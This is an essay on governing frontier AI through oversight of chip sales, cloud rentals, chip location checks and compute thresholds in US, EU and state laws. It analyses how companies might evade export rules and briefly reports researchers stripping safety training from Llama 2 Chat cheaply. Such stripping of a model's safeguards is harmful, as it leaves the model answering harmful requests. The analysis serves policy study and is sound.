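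A stage can be a useful chokepoint even when people can avoid it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the leaked records of a service that charged customers to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic (*Undermining Cybercrime*, 2017). When researchers and police disrupted the service's access to PayPal, it switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch too.

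That is a good result against a business that depends on many casual customers. It is less reassuring when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because the few people who take the trouble to switch may be the most dangerous. Frontier developers are more like the spammers' suppliers than a lone attacker, since they need enormous amounts of equipment month after month and can't easily get it through small, disguised purchases.

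### Carbon and how far upstream to go

*The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) examines where in the economy a government should collect a tax on greenhouse gases. The United States then had about 146 oil refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles. Taxing petrol at the refinery would be far cheaper than measuring every vehicle's emissions.

"The Design of a Carbon Tax" estimates that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points could cover 80% of US emissions. Those points include 146 refineries, 1,438 coal mines and the 500 largest operators of gas wells, a total of 2,084, plus the places where fuel enters the country. The paper estimates that the tax could cover close to 90% at a modest extra cost.

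They considered both the number of companies at each stage and how much a tax there would cover. Coal mines were about as numerous as the generating units that burned coal, but taxing at the mine would also cover industrial users and make it easier to tax the methane that mines release. For gas, they considered taxing at the plants that remove impurities, which would cover the small well operators, but some gas enters the pipelines without passing through a plant and would go untaxed.

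Metcalf and Weisbach also argue that a government should keep adding sources until the benefit of adding one more is no greater than the cost of collecting the tax from it. This is a good argument for leaving most small sources alone. Supporters of targeted oversight make much the same argument about phones and laptops.

However, upstream control suits carbon better than AI, because a unit of fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever someone burns it. An official who knows how much petrol left the refinery can estimate the emissions without knowing who bought it. But the same number of chips could run a translation service or train a model that hacks into hospitals, so an official who has counted the chips still has to find out what the customer is doing with them.

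Partial coverage is also riskier for AI than for a carbon tax. A tax that misses a tenth of emissions leaves the climate a little warmer, but if a government misses one in ten of the most dangerous AI systems, the one it misses could cause the catastrophe the policy was meant to prevent. The stopping rule still works in principle, but the benefit of adding another source is much harder to estimate when a single source might matter more than all the others together.

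### Six stages compared

The older fields suggest six criteria for choosing a stage: how many actors it has, how easily a developer or user could avoid it, what officials could learn there, how close it is to the harm, how many uninvolved people officials would be watching, and whether their own law covers the companies concerned.

| Stage | Number of actors | Ease of avoiding it | What officials could learn | Closeness to harm | Intrusion on uninvolved people | Legal reach |
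|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | One supplier of EUV machines | Very hard for the best chips | Which factory has which machine | Very distant | Almost none | Dutch law, plus foreign pressure |
| Chips | A few designers and factories | Hard, apart from smuggling and older chips | First buyer and quantity | Distant | Low | Mainly US, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Cloud | Five companies own most AI compute, with many smaller firms | Moderate: a developer can own its chips or rent abroad | Customer, number of chips, traffic | Middling | Low if limited to large customers | Countries with data centres or the companies' headquarters |
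| Frontier developers | About a dozen | Hard for a new frontier model, easy with a copy | Training plans, test results, internal use | Fairly close | Low for the public, higher for staff and trade secrets | Mainly US and China, plus markets where they sell |
| App stores | Two dominate phones in most countries | Easy: use a website | The app, but not a model on a distant server | Close for consumer products | Moderate: many small firms | Countries where the stores operate |
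| Devices | Billions | Almost impossible if coverage is complete | Actual use | Closest | Very high | Each country's own territory |

The entries are rough. "About a dozen" developers, for example, is Epoch AI's count from mid-2025, and the number has probably grown.

The main trade-off is between having few actors to watch and being close to the harm. A government could follow every EUV machine with a handful of officials. But a machine in a factory today will make chips for years, and neither ASML nor the factory knows whether a criminal will one day rent one of those chips. At the other end of the supply chain, a record of everything on a criminal's laptop might show the attack itself, but to be sure of having that record, the government would need to record everyone else's laptop too.

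Curl and Rozenshtein treat it as a general rule of AI policy that interventions become blunter the further upstream they are. Blocking the sale of a chip, for example, also stops the harmless work the buyer would have done with it. Monitoring is less blunt, because a buyer who fills in a form still gets the chip. Regulators can therefore reasonably monitor a stage where a ban would be far too broad.

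App stores show that a stage can have few actors and still be a poor chokepoint. Apple and Google could quickly remove a harmful app from most of the world's phones, but its maker could still offer the same service through a website. App stores may be a good place to enforce rules about consumer products, but they are a poor place to look for early signs of a catastrophe because a frontier developer can train and test a model without ever making an app.

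Devices are the hardest stage to avoid, since software has to run on something. This is the best argument for universal monitoring. But that argument depends on complete coverage, and one government can't inspect devices in another country. A foreign attacker could use a machine abroad to attack a hospital in that government's own country.

The same limit affects the upper stages. A country with no chip factory or frontier developer of its own can't simply order a foreign one to hand over its records. It can set conditions on companies that want to sell in its market, as the EU does for general-purpose models, or ask an ally for information. Neither works well against a developer that sells nothing there and whose government refuses to help.

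Frontier developers come closest to avoiding the main trade-off. There are few of them, and they can find out what a model can do before its public release. For many risks, they are also what lawyers call the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, because they can fix a model once instead of leaving millions of users to protect themselves. Their weakness as a chokepoint is that officials have to know who they are and trust what they report.

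Records of chip sales and cloud rentals can help with both problems. They can reveal a new developer that hasn't announced itself, and they can expose a false report. If a company claims to have trained only small models this year, but records show that it rented 100,000 chips from a cloud provider for six months, officials have good reason to ask how it used them.

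## Watching chips and data centres

Officials can compare a developer's account with sales and rental records only if somebody keeps those records. The US government already makes companies keep many of them through its export controls on AI chips. The controls are mainly meant to keep American chips from China, but a company that has to show that its customer isn't Chinese must find out who the customer is. A government that wanted to watch frontier developers would need much the same information.

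### The gap in export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. An article in the National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips onward.

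President Biden's government tried to close this gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for some. Each customer could have bought roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, by the White House's estimate. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models. If it had worked, American officials would have had a record of nearly every large purchase of AI chips outside the United States.

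The rule never reached that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments protested, and that in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, formally ended it 18 months later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau released this new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means companies must obey it while the bureau collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

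The new rule is much narrower than the one it replaces. It applies to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

### How much computing power the rule allows

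A data centre can give these companies access to 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, before anyone needs a licence. TPP is the US government's measure of a chip's speed. It equals the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast and gets the same score. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre crosses the line with its 758th H100. The National Law Review did the same sum for newer chips:

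| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

To see what a customer could do with 758 H100s, suppose it trains a model on them for a year with 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their top speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is:

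758 chips × 989.5 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for its most heavily regulated general-purpose models. A customer that trained with 8-bit arithmetic could do up to twice as many operations and would pass the EU's threshold in a little over six months. With 16-bit arithmetic, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years.

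The rule reaches customers far smaller than a frontier developer. A company that serves a chatbot to a moderate number of customers could easily need 758 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2,300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The 95 servers that hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, without cooling. Guidance that the bureau issued in May 2025 had pointed exporters towards data centres above ten megawatts.

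The threshold is still too high to cover biological design tools. Running at the same 40% of top speed, 758 H100s could have trained AlphaFold 2 in under four days, and a developer willing to wait longer could train a similar tool on a few dozen chips.

The EU's threshold measures use, by counting the operations that went into a model, while the American rule measures capacity, by counting the chips that customers can use at one time. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week crosses the American line, even though it does only about a quarter of the work that 758 chips could do in a year. It could do far more work without crossing the line by renting 700 chips for five years. Idle chips count as well, since the limit applies to access. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because an operator can count chips without knowing what they are computing, but the count is a poor estimate of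 what anyone has trained.

### How the licence works

Suppose a company in the United States wants to sell servers to a data centre in Malaysia that has customers all over Asia. Leaving aside the separate rules for Malaysia, the process goes like this:

1. The seller asks the data centre who its customers are, and who owns or controls them.
2. It works out how much computing power companies from the listed countries get, or will get, from the data centre.
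3. If the total is above 12 million TPP, it must apply to the bureau for a licence. The bureau decides case by case.
4. If the total is below the line, it can ship the servers, but it must warn the buyer that a later change of customers could require a licence.
5. If the data centre later goes over the line, its operator must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

A seller needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. But in export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knows, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

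According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau adds up what all the covered companies receive at a data centre. Eight Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s would therefore put an operator over the limit, even though each is a fairly small customer.

To stop operators from staying under the limit by spreading chips across several buildings, the rule counts the chips in "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources and work as a single whole. The link can be a network connection, so the sites can be in different countries. If an operator gives Chinese customers 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia and manages them as one pool, it needs a licence. It is less clear what happens when a customer rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies, since neither company would exceed the limit by itself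 or have any reason to know about the other.

Intermediaries are another way around the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the bureau also applies it to customers from elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents chips and sells the finished model in Shanghai could therefore count towards the limit. To apply this properly, a data centre would have to know what its customers plan to do as well as who owns them, and when a start-up begins training a model, it may not know who will buy it.

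Data centres that were already above the threshold when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Until the bureau has decided some of these applications, it is hard to say whether "case by case" will mean that most operators can keep their Chinese customers or have to drop them.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. The bureau considers this use much less dangerous. The system may only rank, filter or suggest things, not generate new content, and the seller must report the arrangement.

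This exemption makes sense because a government looking for dangerous models has little reason to care how a shop ranks its products, but it is hard to enforce because the same chips can train a language model. An operator can check for the steady network traffic that a recommender should produce, but a customer could run a real recommender on half of its chips and something else on the rest. Customers would have an incentive to lie about their use of the chips, as did the medicine sellers who relabelled their sales as cosmetics after Visa tightened its rules.

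#### Five countries and the monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The bureau chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up with forbidden users, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but the bureau's summary of the rule names only these five countries.

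Companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need this second licence. In exchange, their suppliers have to send the bureau a report each month. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the report includes the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

These reports are closer to targeted oversight than anything else in the rule. The buyer gets its chips without asking permission, and the government learns who received them, how many, and where. The reporting duty currently applies to only one group of buyers in five countries. If it applied to large sales everywhere, officials could notice a new developer building a big cluster long before it announced a model.

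American data centres are a much bigger omission. Export law covers goods that leave the country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in a Texas data centre. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in Texas without the licence it would need to rent it in Malaysia. More importantly for early warning, the government learns nothing new from the rule about American developers, who own or rent much of the world's AI computing power.

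#### Chip designers and factories

A Chinese company with its own chip design could also avoid American sellers by paying a factory abroad to make the chips. The rule makes this harder by requiring factories to presume that any advanced logic chip a customer orders is for a data centre, and therefore controlled, unless they have an accepted reason to think otherwise. The bureau has removed some of those reasons for designers from China and other listed countries, including the five new ones, so these designers generally need official approval.

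This is a strong place to intervene because so few factories can make such chips. But it also affects some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify for the easier of the two kinds of official status, and will have trouble immediately unless the bureau has already approved them.

### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau control the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. Someone who rents a chip over the internet sends in data and gets back results, but doesn't receive the chip, or necessarily any software. For this reason, the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. WilmerHale note that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to chips.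 Congress hasn't passed the bill into law, so the bureau has now claimed by regulation at least some of the power it had asked Congress for.

The bureau replies that it is still regulating the chips. Under its regulations, changing what a controlled item is used for within a foreign country can count as a "transfer". On this reading, an operator that switches its servers from Thai customers to Chinese ones has transferred them, even if nobody has touched the machines.

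This argument is much stronger for new sales than for old ones. A company that ships a server from California to Malaysia is plainly exporting it, and asking what the buyer will use it for is an ordinary part of export control. It is harder to argue that an operator transfers a server when it signs a contract with a new customer, since it already owns both the server and the building. The 90-day deadline raises the same difficulty, and WilmerHale observe that the bureau doesn't identify which prohibition those licences would lift.

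A 2023 control required a licence for exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau now says this covers any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and that it always did. Companies that understood it differently are supposed to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements contestable, which seems fair given what the bureau used to tell cloud companies.

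Until Congress passes a clear law, a court could strike down the part of the rule that applies to chips after they are sold. That part is particularly valuable for oversight because a data centre may keep its chips for years and change its customers every month.

### Is the purpose safety or rivalry?

Critics of export controls can reasonably suspect that the real aim is to stay ahead of China. Some supporters are open about this. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar praised the rule partly because it would help protect America's lead in the AI race. The bureau gives other reasons, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, which are among the harms that worry supporters of targeted oversight.

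A government can have both aims, and a record of chip sales is equally accurate whatever the motive for collecting it. But the motive affects whom the government watches. A rule written purely for safety would apply equally to any customer that rented enough chips to train a dangerous model. This rule depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered. An American company with 50,000 chips and a reckless plan needs no licence, but a cautious Chinese hospital network with 800 chips might need one.

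Rivalry could also make it harder to extend the system. The United States can press other governments to cooperate, and the rule mentions import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. But a foreign government that sees customer checks as a way to protect American companies has less reason to share information from its own data centres. China, one of the two countries with the most important developers, has almost no reason to share it.

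This objection weakens the case for treating the rule as an example of targeted oversight, but it is much less relevant to the methods, since another government could require the same checks on customers from every country and ask for reports instead of licences.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

The idea of making cloud companies identify their customers comes from banking. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones, because money laundering is hard to see in any single payment. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that supply AI computing power, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

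Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government would set a threshold high enough to leave out developers who aren't working near the frontier, and adjust it as the technology changed. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim thought this could be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can limit a customer's use or cut it off at any time, while a seller can't easily get a chip back.

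The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were much broader than the ones Egan and Heim wanted, because they weren't limited to customers who rented a lot of computing power. The department hadn't issued a final version when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the Biden order that had called for the training reports. The identity checks came from an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

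The November 2026 rule brings customer checks back in a less direct form. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that foreign data centres are expected to check their customers, and chip suppliers have to ask about the results. The government relies on the supplier, who can refuse to sell to a data centre that won't cooperate. The government doesn't automatically receive a list of customers.

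Suppose a company registered in Singapore, whose only shareholder is an investment fund in the Cayman Islands, wants to rent 5,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre has to find out whether someone in China or another listed country owns or controls the fund, directly or indirectly. If the fund won't disclose this, the data centre can't properly answer its own supplier's questions about the customer and risks losing its next shipment of servers, so it has a good commercial reason to turn the customer away.

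The incentive weakens when the data centre does not need more chips, or can buy them from a less careful seller. A customer determined to hide can also lie, for example by using a nominee shareholder whose documents make them look like a real investor. Banks have had these rules for decades and still open accounts for shell companies, so Malaysian data centres are unlikely to do much better.

Holland & Knight expect a significant burden on honest companies throughout the industry. It seems likely to fall hardest on small cloud companies, which don't have a department of export lawyers. Data centres may also not want to tell a supplier about their customers, especially if that supplier does business with their competitors.

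The way the bureau adds up computing power makes this worse because it includes small customers too. If the limit applies to all Chinese customers together, 100 small companies with eight H100s each are enough to cross it. An operator with many customers can't know whether it is under the limit without finding out where the small ones come from. A threshold for each customer, as Egan and Heim had in mind, would avoid this, but customers could evade it more easily by splitting one project among several companies.

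### How to check where a chip is

Sales records show where a chip was supposed to go. An inspector can visit to check whether it is still there, but thousands of visits are expensive and an owner can move the chips the next day. Engineers have therefore proposed using the speed of light to check a chip's location remotely.

A trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server has an upper limit:

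distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second, or 1,200 kilometres in that time, and the signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in China, but it could be anywhere within 600 kilometres of the server, including Singapore itself and parts of Malaysia and Sumatra.

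Light in an optical fibre moves at only about two-thirds of this speed, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres. But an owner who wanted to cheat might use a faster connection, such as a radio link, and the larger figure would still hold.

The owner can't fake a chip's location with a VPN, which passes traffic through a computer in another country, because the detour adds time and extra time makes the chip look further away. The owner could instead put a computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. This computer would need the chip's secret key, so the location check depends on how hard the key is to extract. If someone found a cheap way to extract keys from every chip of one model, location checks on that model would be worthless.

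Slow replies are a more common problem than clever attacks. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the server, an area that includes much of China, or it could be in Malaysia with a bad connection. More servers close to the data centres would help. A chip that is switched off or cut off from the internet won't reply at all, and its silence doesn't show whether it is in a warehouse or has been smuggled. Officials could treat a long silence as a reason to visit, but they would then end up visiting some honest owners with broken equipment.

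The method also works much better for telling Malaysia from China than for telling apart two nearby places on either side of a border. A chip in northern Vietnam might be only a few dozen kilometres from China, and no realistic measurement over the internet would show which country it was in.

#### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's requirement

As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have some form of location verification before export. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't.

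Nvidia has since adopted its own requirement. The Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them show American inspectors which chips they have and where. The US is investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud that was a major Nvidia customer, over whether chips were diverted to China.

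TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how the system works. The data centre installs a program on its servers that sends information about the chips to a service run by Nvidia. The program's code is public, so the data centre can see what it collects. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program can also produce cryptographic proof that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, lacks this feature, so inspectors have weaker evidence about those chips, even though they have had the most time to go missing.

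EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will establish locations during an official inspection, and it hasn't set a deadline for the neoclouds. It also plans to visit customers' sites, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it hasn't disclosed any penalties for those who refuse.

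The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 340,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The requirement will increase coverage, but it leaves out American cloud companies and the chips that Google, AMD and others make.

Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it makes money from the customers it is supposed to check. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the changes affect its resellers in Malaysia and Singapore, where it has a lot of business to lose. Nvidia's announcement came the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Under that pressure, Nvidia may well do a thorough job, but its efforts could weaken once Congress loses interest. Nvidia supports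 writing the remote access rule into law, and a law on location checks would similarly bind its competitors and stay in force after the scandal ends.

Location checks are most useful against smuggling. They are nearly useless against a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. A data centre in Johor could pass every location check while a customer in another country used its chips to train a model that no official knew about. Nvidia seems to accept this limit, since it has also promised to apply the remote access rule worldwide.

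## Where the line is drawn: compute, company size and capability

Officials can use records of chips and cloud customers to find out who has enough computing power to build a frontier model. But a law about frontier developers also has to define them, so that each company knows whether it must report. Lawmakers can base the definition on the compute used to build a model, the size of the company, or what the model can do. Most of the laws in force start with compute.

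### How to estimate training compute

For a typical language model, engineers use a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs two operations with each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more operations.

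Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but less than half of California's threshold of 10^26.

A developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data before training starts, so it can calculate the training compute in advance. Officials can check the result by counting chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, which does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

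The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many newer models is a fraction of the total. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's line. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model well above the line.

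### The lines in law

| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations, and the model can produce language, images or video | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 operations | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
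| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations for its safety duties | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's lower line comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The higher one is a presumption set out in Article 51 of the Act. The developer of a model above 10^25 can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

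Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for an entirely new model. Dangerous changes can take far less compute. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from an earlier model, Llama 2 Chat, which then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

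The revoked American order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could do more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic, while 758 H100s are enough to trigger the export rule of November 2026. Running at full speed, the 50,000-chip cluster would pass 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that New York and California both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. To identify the companies this covers, New York has opened a website where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits.

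There is no equivalent federal law. Several bills in Congress would create one, but none has passed, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is still unclear what the party will do about AI.

In the meantime, American developers may face unpublished limits. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models using criteria it hadn't specified. If this is true, even a crude published threshold would be fairer, because a company now can't know in advance whether the government will object to its model.

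### What it costs to cross the line

A compute threshold is supposed to exempt small developers because they can't afford to reach it. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that enough cloud computing for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, and that no university laboratory or start-up would operate at that level.

Their own assumptions give a much higher cost. They take an H100 that can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, assume that it reaches 30% of this speed, and put the rent at $5.60 an hour:

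10^26 ÷ (990 trillion × 0.3) ≈ 337 billion seconds ≈ 93.5 million hours

93.5 million hours × $5.60 ≈ $524 million

The paper's $100 million is the cost of 2 × 10^25 operations, its figure for GPT-4. "At least $100 million" is still true, but on the paper's assumptions the cost is five times that.

The rent they assumed was normal at the time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) found cloud prices between $4.76 and $6.33 an hour in May 2023. It assumed that a very large customer might pay $2.50, and estimated that the chip and its electricity alone cost about $1 an hour over five years. Prices between two and three dollars had become common by 2025. Each dollar on the hourly price adds about $94 million to the cost of 10^26 operations, so it is easy to redo the sum when prices change:

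| Training compute | H100 hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Cost at $5.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 935 | $2,300 | $5,200 |
| 10^23 | 93,500 | $230,000 | $520,000 |
| 10^25 | 9.35 million | $23 million | $52 million |
| 10^26 | 93.5 million | $234 million | $524 million |

These figures cover only one successful training run, not staff, data, experiments or failed runs, which can easily cost more than the run itself. A developer could pay less for the run if it used its chips more efficiently, trained with 8-bit arithmetic or rented newer chips.

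A start-up that had raised a billion dollars could pay for a run of 10^26 operations by renting chips at $2.50 an hour each, so Sastry and colleagues were too confident that only large companies would reach the line. Buying the chips would cost more. To finish the run in 100 days, a developer would need about 39,000 H100s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the chips would cost almost $1.2 billion, not counting a building or networking equipment. The run would be small for OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates was using about 45 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as those 39,000 chips provide.

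Many more companies could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and a well-funded university laboratory could pass 10^23. Some researchers propose even lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties and found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. A student with one H100 could reach 10^21 in about six weeks. A government that enforced that threshold would have to watch a huge number of small users, which targeted oversight is meant to avoid.

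Lawmakers can also write a training-cost threshold into the law, as California's legislature did in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). After amendments, the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million only if the rent for a chip fell below $1.07 an hour. The cost condition would therefore have made little difference at first, but it would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

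### What training compute leaves out

The case for a compute threshold depends on the link between training compute and capability. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that this link is too unreliable to support regulation. Scaling laws are observed patterns, not laws of nature, and a threshold can quickly become obsolete.

The strongest evidence for her view came in September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed SB 1047, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1 did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI also released a far smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models in the same subjects and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

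Models like these do better when they use more compute to work through a problem. They use it during inference, after someone has asked a question, so it doesn't count towards training compute. In the British tests of hacking ability, each model could use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt. A customer who can pay for that many tokens may get much more dangerous help from a model than you would expect from its training compute.

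Developers have also changed how they train models. They used to spend nearly all the compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to improve the model. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave post-training out of the compute count because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and because other companies might repeat it many times. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, and many observers expected that share to rise.

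Leaving out post-training now looks like a mistake. Heim and Koessler themselves say that it can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. At the upper end, a model with 10^25 operations of pre-training could perform like one with 2 × 10^26. The EU avoids part of this problem by counting all compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. California also counts later training. But counting this compute can't solve the whole problem, because post-training often improves a model more than its share of the compute would suggest.

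Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that when progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, governments could use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable the next model would be, and prepare for it. If progress comes from elsewhere, they may still know how large a training run is but be much less able to predict what the resulting model can do.

#### Disputes over what to count

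Even a simple compute threshold can be hard to apply. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the developer could either count the wasted compute or leave it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such problems, some of them much harder. If a model keeps learning after its release, it isn't clear when training ends. If a developer uses a frontier model to invent a cheaper way of training, it isn't clear whether the next model should count as a frontier model because of its origins.

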